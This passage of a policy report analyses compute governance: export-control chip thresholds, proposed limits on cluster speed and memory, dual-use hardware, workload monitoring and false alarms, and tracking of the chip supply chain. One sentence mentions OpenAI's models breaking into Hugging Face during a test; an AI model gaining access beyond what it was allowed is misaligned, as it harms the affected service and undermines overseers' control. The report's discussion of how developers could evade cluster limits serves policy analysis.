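These controls were mainly about military and strategic competition with China. BIS described the 2022 and 2023 rules as limiting China's access to chips "critical for military advantage" and responding to China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. When it loosened the terms in January 2026, it cited the need to maintain American technological superiority. The November rule is meant to make it harder for companies in rival countries to train advanced models, and BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop them from avoiding existing restrictions by renting computing power.

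Some of the reasons overlap with catastrophic risk. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the Diffusion Framework, warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help with weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber operations. Johnson also connects the November rule to growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons. But in all these cases the danger comes from who has the chips. An H100 in a Texas data centre needs no export licence, whatever its owner trains on it. The export rules also had no bearing on the test that went wrong when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

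The speed of a single chip is also a poor measure of what its owner could build. About 195,000 H20s could train a model as fast as the 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, if their owner could afford the chips and electricity and manage to connect them. A limit on each chip makes dangerous training slower and more expensive, which may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but a government worried about the model itself needs to know how many chips are working together.

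TPP, however, is useful for either purpose. Officials can use it to add up the performance of different chips, and exporters already calculate it. A safety rule could use the same unit and records but set its own limits. MIRI's draft treaty already defines cluster size partly in TPP.

### Limits on whole clusters

President Biden's executive order also required companies to report large computing clusters and their locations to the government. The requirement covered machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. That speed is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips, the size of xAI's later site in Memphis.

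The requirement for a single data centre left an obvious loophole. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (Harned) points out that newer methods of training across several sites might let a developer build a frontier model without using any cluster that met the definition. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, copied both numbers but dropped the single-site condition.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the executive order through quarterly reports. Companies would have had to report if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, had a cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second with connections above 300 Gbit/s, or planned to do either within six months. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order, and the rule never took effect. The duty to report clusters ended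 before anyone could learn much from it, including whether companies would have reported accurately.

Treaty proposals set much lower limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposed limits on cluster speed ranging from 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s, along with MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow larger clusters only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough to be affected, but three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit.

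The table shows how long a cluster at each limit would take to finish training runs of three sizes, assuming 40% utilisation and 1.4 kilowatts per H100.

| Cluster limit | H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and 2024 proposal (10^20 FLOP/s) | 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| Export rule of November 2026 (12,000,000 TPP) | 760 | 1.1 MW | 39 days | 1.1 years | 11 years |
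| Lowest speed limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's list (10^17 FLOP/s) | 100 | 140 kW | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| MIRI's treaty | 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |

The executive order's cluster limit was far too high to cover every site that could train a model above the order's own compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A company could have finished a run of that size in about a hundred days on a cluster less than a third of the reportable size. The order covered this gap by requiring developers to report the training run itself, but this depended on their honesty. A cluster limit is most useful as a check on such reports, which requires setting it low enough to include the smallest cluster that could do the training in a reasonable time.

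If a year is a reasonable time for a training run, the limit should be about 8,000 H100s for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, 800 for 10^25 and 80 for 10^24. The new export rule's limit is close to the 800 figure, although it seems to have been chosen for other reasons. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is a fifth of what this method gives for its ban at 10^24 FLOP. It needs some of that margin because an evader could combine several small clusters. Ten clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months if they worked together without losing efficiency.

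Better training methods would also shrink the margin. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments may have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. If that compute falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. The rule would then cover small businesses and university departments, and soon afterwards the owners of gaming cards.

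### Speed, connections, memory or power?

MIRI uses speed as its main measure because a limit on speed also limits how much training anyone can do in secret in a given time. It considers memory and other features important, but less important than speed. The main objection is that two clusters with the same speed can differ a lot in what they can train.

Connections matter because the chips in a training run must keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of updates in 16-bit numbers is about 200 gigabytes, which takes about 5 seconds to send at 300 Gbit/s and 64 seconds at 25 Gbit/s. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because home internet connections do not reach it, and would treat chips connected faster than that as one cluster. But developers can reduce the need for fast links by exchanging updates less often, and work on the H800 has already shown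 that a determined engineering team can do well with slower ones. It is therefore risky for a rule to depend on a minimum connection speed, since an evader can stay below it. MIRI's definition avoids much of this problem by also counting chips that are in the same place, or that work together on one task over any connection, though someone would still have to discover that the chips were working together.

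The case for limiting memory comes from this kind of distributed training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) observes that neither the executive order nor the 2024 proposal counted memory. Fifty A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each have slightly less combined speed than 16 H100s, so they would fall below a limit based on speed alone. Together they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times the 1,280 gigabytes of the H100s. The paper proposes covering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, and MIRI's draft now includes both limits. Barnett also suggests responding to distributed training with a cap on memory before lowering the permitted size of every cluster.

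More memory lets an evader train larger models efficiently, as a rough calculation shows. A standard training method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, to hold the parameter itself and the figures used to adjust it. A cluster with 1,280 gigabytes can therefore train a model of about 80 billion parameters without splitting it across slow connections, while one with 4,000 gigabytes can handle about 250 billion. At the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind's scaling research recommended, those models would take about 8 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. An evader with less memory could train a smaller model on more text, which uses compute less efficiently, or move some of the data to slower memory outside the chip, which takes more time. A memory limit is worthwhile because it makes cheating harder and adds little to the burden of a rule that already limits speed.

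MIRI's limit on cluster size would do much less to stop people running a dangerous model that already exists than to stop them training one. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which would fit on a cluster within the limit. He argues that once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would need to monitor even small clusters able to run it, and that preventing the training would be far easier.

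Electrical power is the easiest quantity to measure from outside. Utilities already meter it, and the European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for nearly 400 H100s, to report their energy use. None of the AI rules described here uses power as a threshold. A fixed limit would allow more training every year because chips keep getting more efficient. A B200 does nearly three times as much work per watt as an A100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published an estimate of how often it would raise a false alarm. A power threshold could also miss small training runs. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters released in 2022, used an average of only 150 kilowatts in training, based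 on the figure Ansari cites of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day.

Power is still a reasonable way to decide which buildings to ask about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A site of that size could hold about 7,000 H100s and reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in six weeks, so a government relying on power and satellite images would overlook many clusters large enough to reach it.

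Combining the measures is probably better than choosing one. A rule could require owners to register any cluster above a modest limit in TPP or memory, wherever its chips are, and use electricity records to look for owners who had not registered. Aarne and Petrie favour a low threshold for registration because it costs little and makes it easier to extend oversight later if small clusters turn out to be dangerous. Setting the exact limit would still take work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technology for setting compute thresholds as ready, but rate criteria for deciding which data centres need monitoring as only "medium", meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice.

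## How do ordinary uses of the same hardware complicate a trigger?

A register of every large cluster would mostly list owners who are doing nothing dangerous, because the hardware that trains frontier models also has many other uses. The same chip design can go into gaming cards and AI servers, the same data centre can run climate simulations, serve business customers and train a frontier model, and the same chip can be used to train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next. A rule can exempt gaming cards, but an official who wants to distinguish training from answering questions needs to know what the chip is doing.

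### A gaming card above the export limit

The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's fastest gaming card when it came out in October 2022. American export rules score chips by their processing performance (TPP), and the card's published speeds give it a TPP of about 5,285, above the limit of 4,800. On 17 October 2023 Nvidia (2023) told investors that the revised rules would require a licence to export the card to China and several other countries. The card was the only product Nvidia listed that was not meant for data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Govt Restricts Shipments of GeForce RTX 4090 to China, Other Countries*.

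The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", but only if their performance score is below 4,800. For gaming chips above that, an exception let sellers ship to China if they notified the agency first. The exclusion was meant to keep the rule from covering more consumer chips over time, but a fixed cut-off cannot do that for long because gaming cards get faster with each generation. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, scores about 6,700.

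Within a week, on 23 October, the government told Nvidia that some of the controls applied immediately instead of from mid-November. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that the order used the same phrase, covering chips that scored 4,800 or more and were "designed or marketed for datacenters". The products it named did not include the RTX 4090.

Nvidia then made a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about 11% fewer processing cores and a score just under the limit. It did the same in the next generation with the RTX 5090 D, which scores about 4,750. The table compares the RTX 4090 and the 4090 D with two data-centre cards that Nvidia builds from the same silicon design.

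| Card | Market | TPP | Performance density | Shipping to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | Data centres | 5,864 | 9.6 | Licence |
| L40 | Data centres | 2,896 | 4.8 | Licence or advance notice |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Licence or advance notice |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 4,707 | 7.7 | Neither |

The RTX 4090 D is much faster than the L40 by this measure, yet only the L40 needed clearance, because Nvidia sells it for data centres. A test based on marketing is easy to apply, but it depends on the seller's description and doesn't cover how the buyer uses the chip. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming cards and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms.

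Still, the label reflects some differences. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and no fast direct link to other cards. Nvidia also halves the card's speed in the mode developers normally use for training, to about 165 trillion operations a second. The gaming card is therefore about a sixth as fast as an H100 for training, although its TPP is a third of the H100's.

Aarne and Petrie think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer cards. They expect intelligence agencies and inspectors to notice a state or large company using them at scale, and suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary buyers. Makers could also restrict what the cards can run, as they do with game consoles. Sastry and colleagues are less confident. They point out that nothing fundamental prevents someone from training a model on many linked gaming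 cards, and that a determined developer might accept the lost performance.

Exempting consumer GPUs looks safe for a threshold aimed at very large training runs. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 H100s, and replacing them would take about 174,000 RTX 4090s, an order somebody would probably notice. The exemption is harder to defend alongside a very low cluster limit. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100s, which equal about 48 RTX 4090s by total processing performance (TPP). A large gaming café could exceed that, so the rule would cover the café unless consumer GPUs were exempt, but the exemption would give evaders a source of chips.

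### How few chips would a rule cover?

The best argument that a hardware rule can leave most people alone is that AI chips are rare. Heim and Pilz estimate that they made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, but the share has since grown. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* expects slightly under 20 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 1.05 trillion chips of all kinds sold in 2025. Deloitte gives the share as 0.2%, but its figures work out to about 0.002%, or one chip in 50,000. That is roughly eight times the older estimate, though the two may not count AI chips in the same way.

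Comparing AI chips with all chips makes the overlap look smaller than it is, because most chips could never train an AI model. Deloitte estimates that the average chip sells for 74 cents. Sastry and colleagues estimated that even among high-end chips, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% in 2022, which is better evidence that the overlap is small.

A rule on finished AI chips would affect few products but a large part of the chip industry's revenue. Gartner (2026) expects AI data centres to account for 36.5% of that revenue in 2026 and 53% by 2030. Chip companies therefore have good reason to fight over the rule's wording.

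A rule further up the supply chain would affect more industries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the companies that make memory for AI chips also supply makers of phones, cars and game consoles, and demand for AI chips raised prices in all of those industries in 2025. Restricting memory production to slow AI would raise those prices further.

### Science, business and bitcoin

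Limiting a rule to AI chips exempts most gamers but leaves the other two forms of dual use, because many owners of AI chips never train a frontier model. *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centres. A typical new one had a capacity of about 20 megawatts, enough to power about 16,000 H100s. That many chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days, but most data centres of that size hold ordinary servers.

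Scientific supercomputers are harder to separate from AI clusters because many now use the same chips. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors of the H100's generation. Scientists use it to simulate the climate and to train language models. At 40% utilisation, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about four months.

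A regulator can tell some older supercomputers from AI clusters by number format, because simulations have traditionally used 64-bit numbers while AI training can use 16 bits or fewer. This doesn't work for a supercomputer built from H100s, which are about 15 times faster with 16-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. A cluster of 24,000 H100s bought for physics would also be excellent for AI, so a blanket exemption for science would be risky. It would make more sense to register the machine and ask its operator, usually a public body, to report any large AI training run.

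Bitcoin mining complicates a power-based trigger in particular. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that mining used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of nearly 16 gigawatts. Most of that goes to chips that can do only the calculation bitcoin requires, so they cannot train an AI model. An inspector could rule out such a site in minutes, but no one could do so from satellite images or electricity readings alone.

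Until September 2022, people mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum on graphics cards, including gaming cards, and Nvidia's ban on using its gaming software in data centres made an exception for mining. Some mining companies have since moved into AI, including CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner and is now a large provider of AI computing. Regulators would have to check mining sites more than once, because their owners already have the power connections and cooling that AI chips need and could switch to AI later.

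### Training or answering questions?

A company that has finished training a model can use the same chips to run it. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips are typically used for frontier training for about 3.9 years after release, and many are used for other tasks after that. A list of chips bought for training would therefore go out of date even if every buyer had stated its purpose truthfully.

Training leaves detectable patterns in how chips are used. In a conventional run, thousands of chips work in step, exchange updates at regular intervals and draw a lot of power for weeks. When chips run models for customers, traffic tends to rise and fall with demand, and small groups of chips can handle separate requests. Ansari reports that software trained to recognise these patterns identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The software used data on power consumption,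 network traffic, memory traffic and processor activity.

That result came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who deliberately disguises training. Ansari expects training and inference to become harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning supports this view, because a model trained this way spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference. A cluster generating millions of answers may be serving customers or training the next model.

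### When most alarms are false

If 1,000 sites exceed a cluster limit and 20 of them train frontier models, a trigger based on size alone flags all 20, but 98% of the sites it flags are doing something else. Lowering the limit to flag a twenty-first site hidden below it would add many more harmless ones.

Other information can improve these odds. Suppose that only 300 of the 1,000 sites connect their chips closely enough for a large training run, including all 20 frontier sites. Of the other 280, 80 train smaller models and 200 do science or inference. Software that classifies workloads with 95% accuracy in each group would flag 19 frontier sites, 76 sites training smaller models and 10 sites doing science or inference. Suppose also that checking customers' identities clears 90% of the false alarms and none of the frontier sites.

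| Information used | Sites flagged | Frontier sites among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Size and interconnection | 300 | 20 | 7% |
| Size, interconnection and workload | 105 | 19 | 18% |
| All of these and customer | 28 | 19 | 68% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a workload test with a high score is not enough on its own. Most of its false alarms come from sites that train AI below the frontier. It also misses one frontier site. In practice, that site might well belong to a developer trying to hide, since other developers have no reason to disguise their work.

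Each improvement requires the owner to reveal more. Information about interconnection is the least sensitive, because an operator can describe its network without revealing anything about its customers, though some companies treat the layout as a trade secret. Workload data would be easy to collect, because cloud providers already record chip-hours, power and network use for billing and fraud detection. But it is more sensitive, because anyone who saw it could estimate when a laboratory had started a large run and how big it was, and perhaps guess when its next model would appear.

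Checks on customers reveal the most. A provider would have to ask who owns the company renting the chips, who runs it and what it plans to do. President Biden's executive order set a precedent by calling for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Ansari describes a less intrusive proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at code or data. The proposal would not cover companies that own their chips, and a customer could avoid the warning by dividing its work among several providers.

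O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless monitoring of AI hardware could give governments a new means of surveillance. Some researchers hope that chips will eventually prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else. Ansari thinks this still needs research before governments could rely on it for large clusters. Until then, officials who want fewer false alarms have to accept more intrusive monitoring.

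The right choice depends on what happens to a flagged site. If its owner only has to fill in a form, finding 20 frontier developers justifies 980 unnecessary forms, and there is little reason to collect customers' names. If officials can shut the site down, even the last row of the table is not accurate enough, because about a third of the closures would be mistakes. Under a sensible rule, officials would screen sites by size first and request more sensitive information only from those that remain in doubt.

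### Frontier ability on a gaming card

Consumer hardware also matters after training. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single top gaming card matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier on standard tests. One example is gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released that month. It runs in 16 gigabytes of memory and performs about as well on common tests as o3-mini, which the company had launched in January.

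Such models fit because developers can store each parameter in very few bits. At four bits each, 32 billion parameters take 16 gigabytes, which leaves some room for working memory on an RTX 4090. Training takes far more computation. One RTX 4090 at 40% utilisation would need about 480 years to perform 10^24 operations.

The lag is probably longer in practice than on tests. Small models often do better on familiar kinds of test questions than on long, unfamiliar tasks, and developers may tune them for the tests. If the lag for hacking were at most a year, a gaming card could run something comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by about spring 2027. Even a two-year lag would give software companies little time to repair the flaws such a model can find.

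Open models weaken one of the arguments for exempting consumer cards. Aarne and Petrie reason that criminals with a few gaming cards would pose little threat because they would be unlikely to obtain the weights of powerful models, but the makers of open models publish their weights. Aarne and Petrie also point out that restricting new cards would do little to hamper a malicious user, since governments could hardly recall the cards people already own. Ansari cites research by Puri showing that small models can be dangerous, and that lowering compute limits enough to stop them would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

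### Chemicals and plutonium

Governments have regulated dual-use materials before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets industry keep using many of the same substances. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts consistent with that purpose. It also sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, largely by how much legitimate use they have.

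Schedule 1 covers substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and even a research laboratory must be declared if it makes more than 100 grams a year. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Plants must declare it above one tonne a year. For Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene, which industry uses in huge quantities to make plastics, the thresholds are 30 tonnes for declarations and 200 tonnes for routine inspections.

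AI rules could likewise set a lower threshold where there are fewer innocent explanations. President Biden's order did something similar for biological models. The convention also protects trade secrets by letting a plant cover equipment or restrict an inspector's route if it can show its compliance in another way.

Inspectors can't identify a dangerous use of computing by taking a sample, as they can with a chemical. An inspector who samples a chemical can establish that it is phosgene, whose effects on the body are well known. But the same amount of computing on the same chips, such as 10^25 operations, could produce a translation system or a model skilled at hacking, so the inspector would have to examine the training data or test the finished model.

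The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a unit closer to a compute threshold, called a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, such as about a month for material that is ready to use in a weapon.

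Ansari thinks AI chips resemble nuclear material in several ways. Both are dual-use, expensive and countable, and both come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them with the same instruments.

The IAEA's significant quantity also has a firmer basis than any compute threshold, because physicists can calculate how much plutonium sustains an explosive chain reaction. They still argue about the margin. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms, less than the IAEA's figure, and critics say a skilled designer would need less. But the physics does not change from year to year, while the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling.

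Chips also differ from plutonium in that training does not use them up. Sixteen H100s can perform any number of operations if they run for long enough, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium do not increase with time. A nuclear-style limit for AI would therefore have to combine the number of chips with the time they could run unobserved, much as the IAEA pairs its quantities with deadlines for detection. Even that limit would apply only to training, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, while every additional bomb requires more plutonium or uranium.

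## What can the chip supply chain reveal about approaching danger?

An inspector who finds eight kilograms of plutonium missing knows roughly what somebody could build with it. Someone who learns that a factory has ordered more lithography machines, or that a field in Texas has a new electrical substation, knows much less about what AI could do. Inferring danger from these facts requires assuming that the factory will make AI chips, that somebody will install them in a large cluster, that the cluster will train a frontier model, and that the model will be able to do serious harm. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and each step takes time.

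### From a machine order to a dangerous model

The table gives the usual delay at each step and the main reasons why the expected result may not follow.

| Observation | Expected result | Usual delay | Why it may not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for chipmaking machines | More factory output | Years | The factory may make chips for phones or cars |
| Use of wafers, memory and packaging | Finished AI chips | A few months | Some chips fail, and designs need different amounts of each part |
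| Sale of AI chips | Working cluster | Weeks to months | The buyer may be a server maker, or may lack power |
| Cleared land and a power connection | Working data centre | One to 3.6 years | Owners delay, shrink or cancel projects |
| Working cluster | Trained model | Two to four months for a large run | The chips may serve customers or run experiments |
| Trained model | Known ability | Days to many months | Tests can miss what a model can do |

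Chip factories are the slowest part of the supply chain to expand. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in May that chip production had become the main limit on new AI computing, and that adding capacity takes years. Data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to build and bring into operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

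These delays overlap, because companies put up buildings while they wait for chips. A chip is in use about three months after its sale, and a large training run takes another two to four. Chip sales therefore give roughly five to seven months' notice of the first large model trained on those chips, while land clearing usually gives a year or more.

Tracking parts gives slightly earlier notice than tracking chip sales, if the observer picks the right part. Packaging and memory, not processor silicon, limited AI chip output in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

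All these delays are for companies building openly for profit. A government in a hurry, or one trying to hide a project, might be faster or slower. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes among its open research questions how long an actor would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of ability.

The uncertainties also differ greatly in size, and even a perfect count of the world's chips would remove only the smallest of them. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales are typically accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Utilisation ranges from 20% to 60%, which adds a factor of three. The share of a company's chips used for its biggest training run could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly all. Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls range from a factor of three per year to a factor of sixty.

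### How researchers count chips and data centres

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates sales by dividing revenue by price. According to its methodology, it checked its Nvidia estimates against figures from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He disclosed that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. For Google's chips, Epoch AI works from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps make them. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon.

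Figures based on company accounts arrive late. In October 2026, Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had started shipping its newest generation of chips, Rubin, but Nvidia's latest accounts ran only to July and included no Rubin sales. Accounts also don't show when chips start running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker. The chips can then wait weeks or months to be switched on.

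Epoch AI's data-centre researchers find AI data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish them from warehouses. They then look for company statements and the air-pollution permits that diesel generators normally require. They estimate how much power the computers use from the size and number of the cooling fans, and the owner and opening date suggest which chips are inside.

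The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But when they misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. They expect about 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes it harder for a government to reproduce the work.

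### How much computing power there is, and who has it

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. Allowing three months for installation, this matches Epoch's estimate that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from a factor of roughly six in 2023. If sales kept growing at the current rate, companies would have sold more than 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and about 40 million would be running.

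Data-centre records give a similar total. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 99 sites in late November, with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that its database includes about 46% of the world's AI compute, which implies about 34 gigawatts worldwide. At the average efficiency of the five largest sites, that would be 37 million H100-equivalents, though older sites do less computing per megawatt. Epoch AI uses its sales figures to work out the 46%, so the two totals are not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence. Its range for the share is 30% to 79%, so the total could be between 20 and 52 gigawatts.

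Five American companies owned 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, but other companies often use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents that December, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Together they were using about 6 million of the 16 million then running. The order at the top is uncertain, since Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

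The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. Customs records and domestic production data suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) puts the shares at about 75% and 15%, but it measures the performance of known large clusters, whereas the customs figures cover chips of all owners. It also found that companies' share had grown rapidly while that of governments and universities shrank.

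### What a million chips could do

A count of chips sets an upper limit on how much training their owner can have done. Take a million H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, working at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

That is enough for about thirty training runs at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for the five largest sites Epoch AI knows of and for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, which Epoch AI describes in *Huawei Horinger*.

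| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 4.6 × 10^27 | 2 days |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 3 days |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 4 days |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4 days |
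| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 36 days |

These figures assume 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which would double the figures, so a million H100-equivalents could do about sixty runs. Anyone claiming that a training run was impossible should also assume full utilisation, because utilisation can exceed the typical 40%. With 8-bit numbers and full utilisation, the limit for a million H100-equivalents over 90 days is about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

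The limit is most useful for ruling out small owners. A university with 1,000 H100s could perform only about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, even at full speed with 8-bit numbers. A regulator enforcing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could safely leave the university alone unless it rented more chips or trained for much longer.

The limit rules out almost nothing of interest for the largest companies. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The largest training run by any developer that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 used about a tenth of that. The limit also doesn't show whether OpenAI used those chips for one large run, hundreds of experiments, or answering a billion people's questions.

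The limit also doesn't apply to someone who starts from a finished model. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. And the limit becomes less reassuring each year because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

### Is a surge in chip orders a warning?

A signal is useful only if it is much more likely when danger is near than when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

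odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if danger is near ÷ chance of it otherwise)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that some developer will have a catastrophically dangerous model within a year. Chip orders then surge. If the chance of a surge was 95% with such a model less than a year away and 90% otherwise, the official should raise the estimate from 5% to about 5.3%. These probabilities are invented, but there are good reasons to think the two chances of a surge are close.

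Orders for AI chips surge for many ordinary reasons. Google and Meta use the chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see, and cloud companies buy them to rent out. OpenAI, with around a billion users to serve, planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Governments can also cause a surge, as when the United States relaxed its export rules in January 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimates that the change could have allowed up to a million more chips to go to China.

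A change in chip design can produce an equally dramatic jump in shipped computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, to 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful design. An alarm set to trigger when shipped computing power doubled would have gone off without anyone having trained anything unusual.

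Shipments are an especially poor guide during a shortage, because they depend mainly on how much the factories can make. A laboratory that wanted twice as many chips for a dangerous project might have to wait, and total shipments would barely change. Its order would be a better guide, but buyers who fear a shortage have good reason to order early and ask for more than they need.

More computing power probably brings dangerous abilities closer, but an official who expects it to grow by a factor of 2.5 each year has already taken this into account. Only growth well above that forecast would be new information, and even that would show only that progress in general might be speeding up, not who was doing what.

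An unexplained site is a better signal, because a developer hiding a dangerous project would still need somewhere to put its chips. If such a site were ten times as likely to appear when a hidden project exists as when none does, finding one would raise the estimated probability of a project from 1% to about 9%. That would justify a phone call or a visit, but hardly a shutdown.

Ten may be too high, because innocent companies are also secretive. Epoch AI's researchers often cannot find out who rents a data centre, since cloud companies and AI laboratories keep their contracts private. They found unlisted sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus, and these turned out to belong to Amazon and Microsoft. In Madison County, Mississippi, they followed up a newspaper report, found freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. An unexplained purchase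 is similarly ambiguous, since the buyer may be a server maker filling another company's order.

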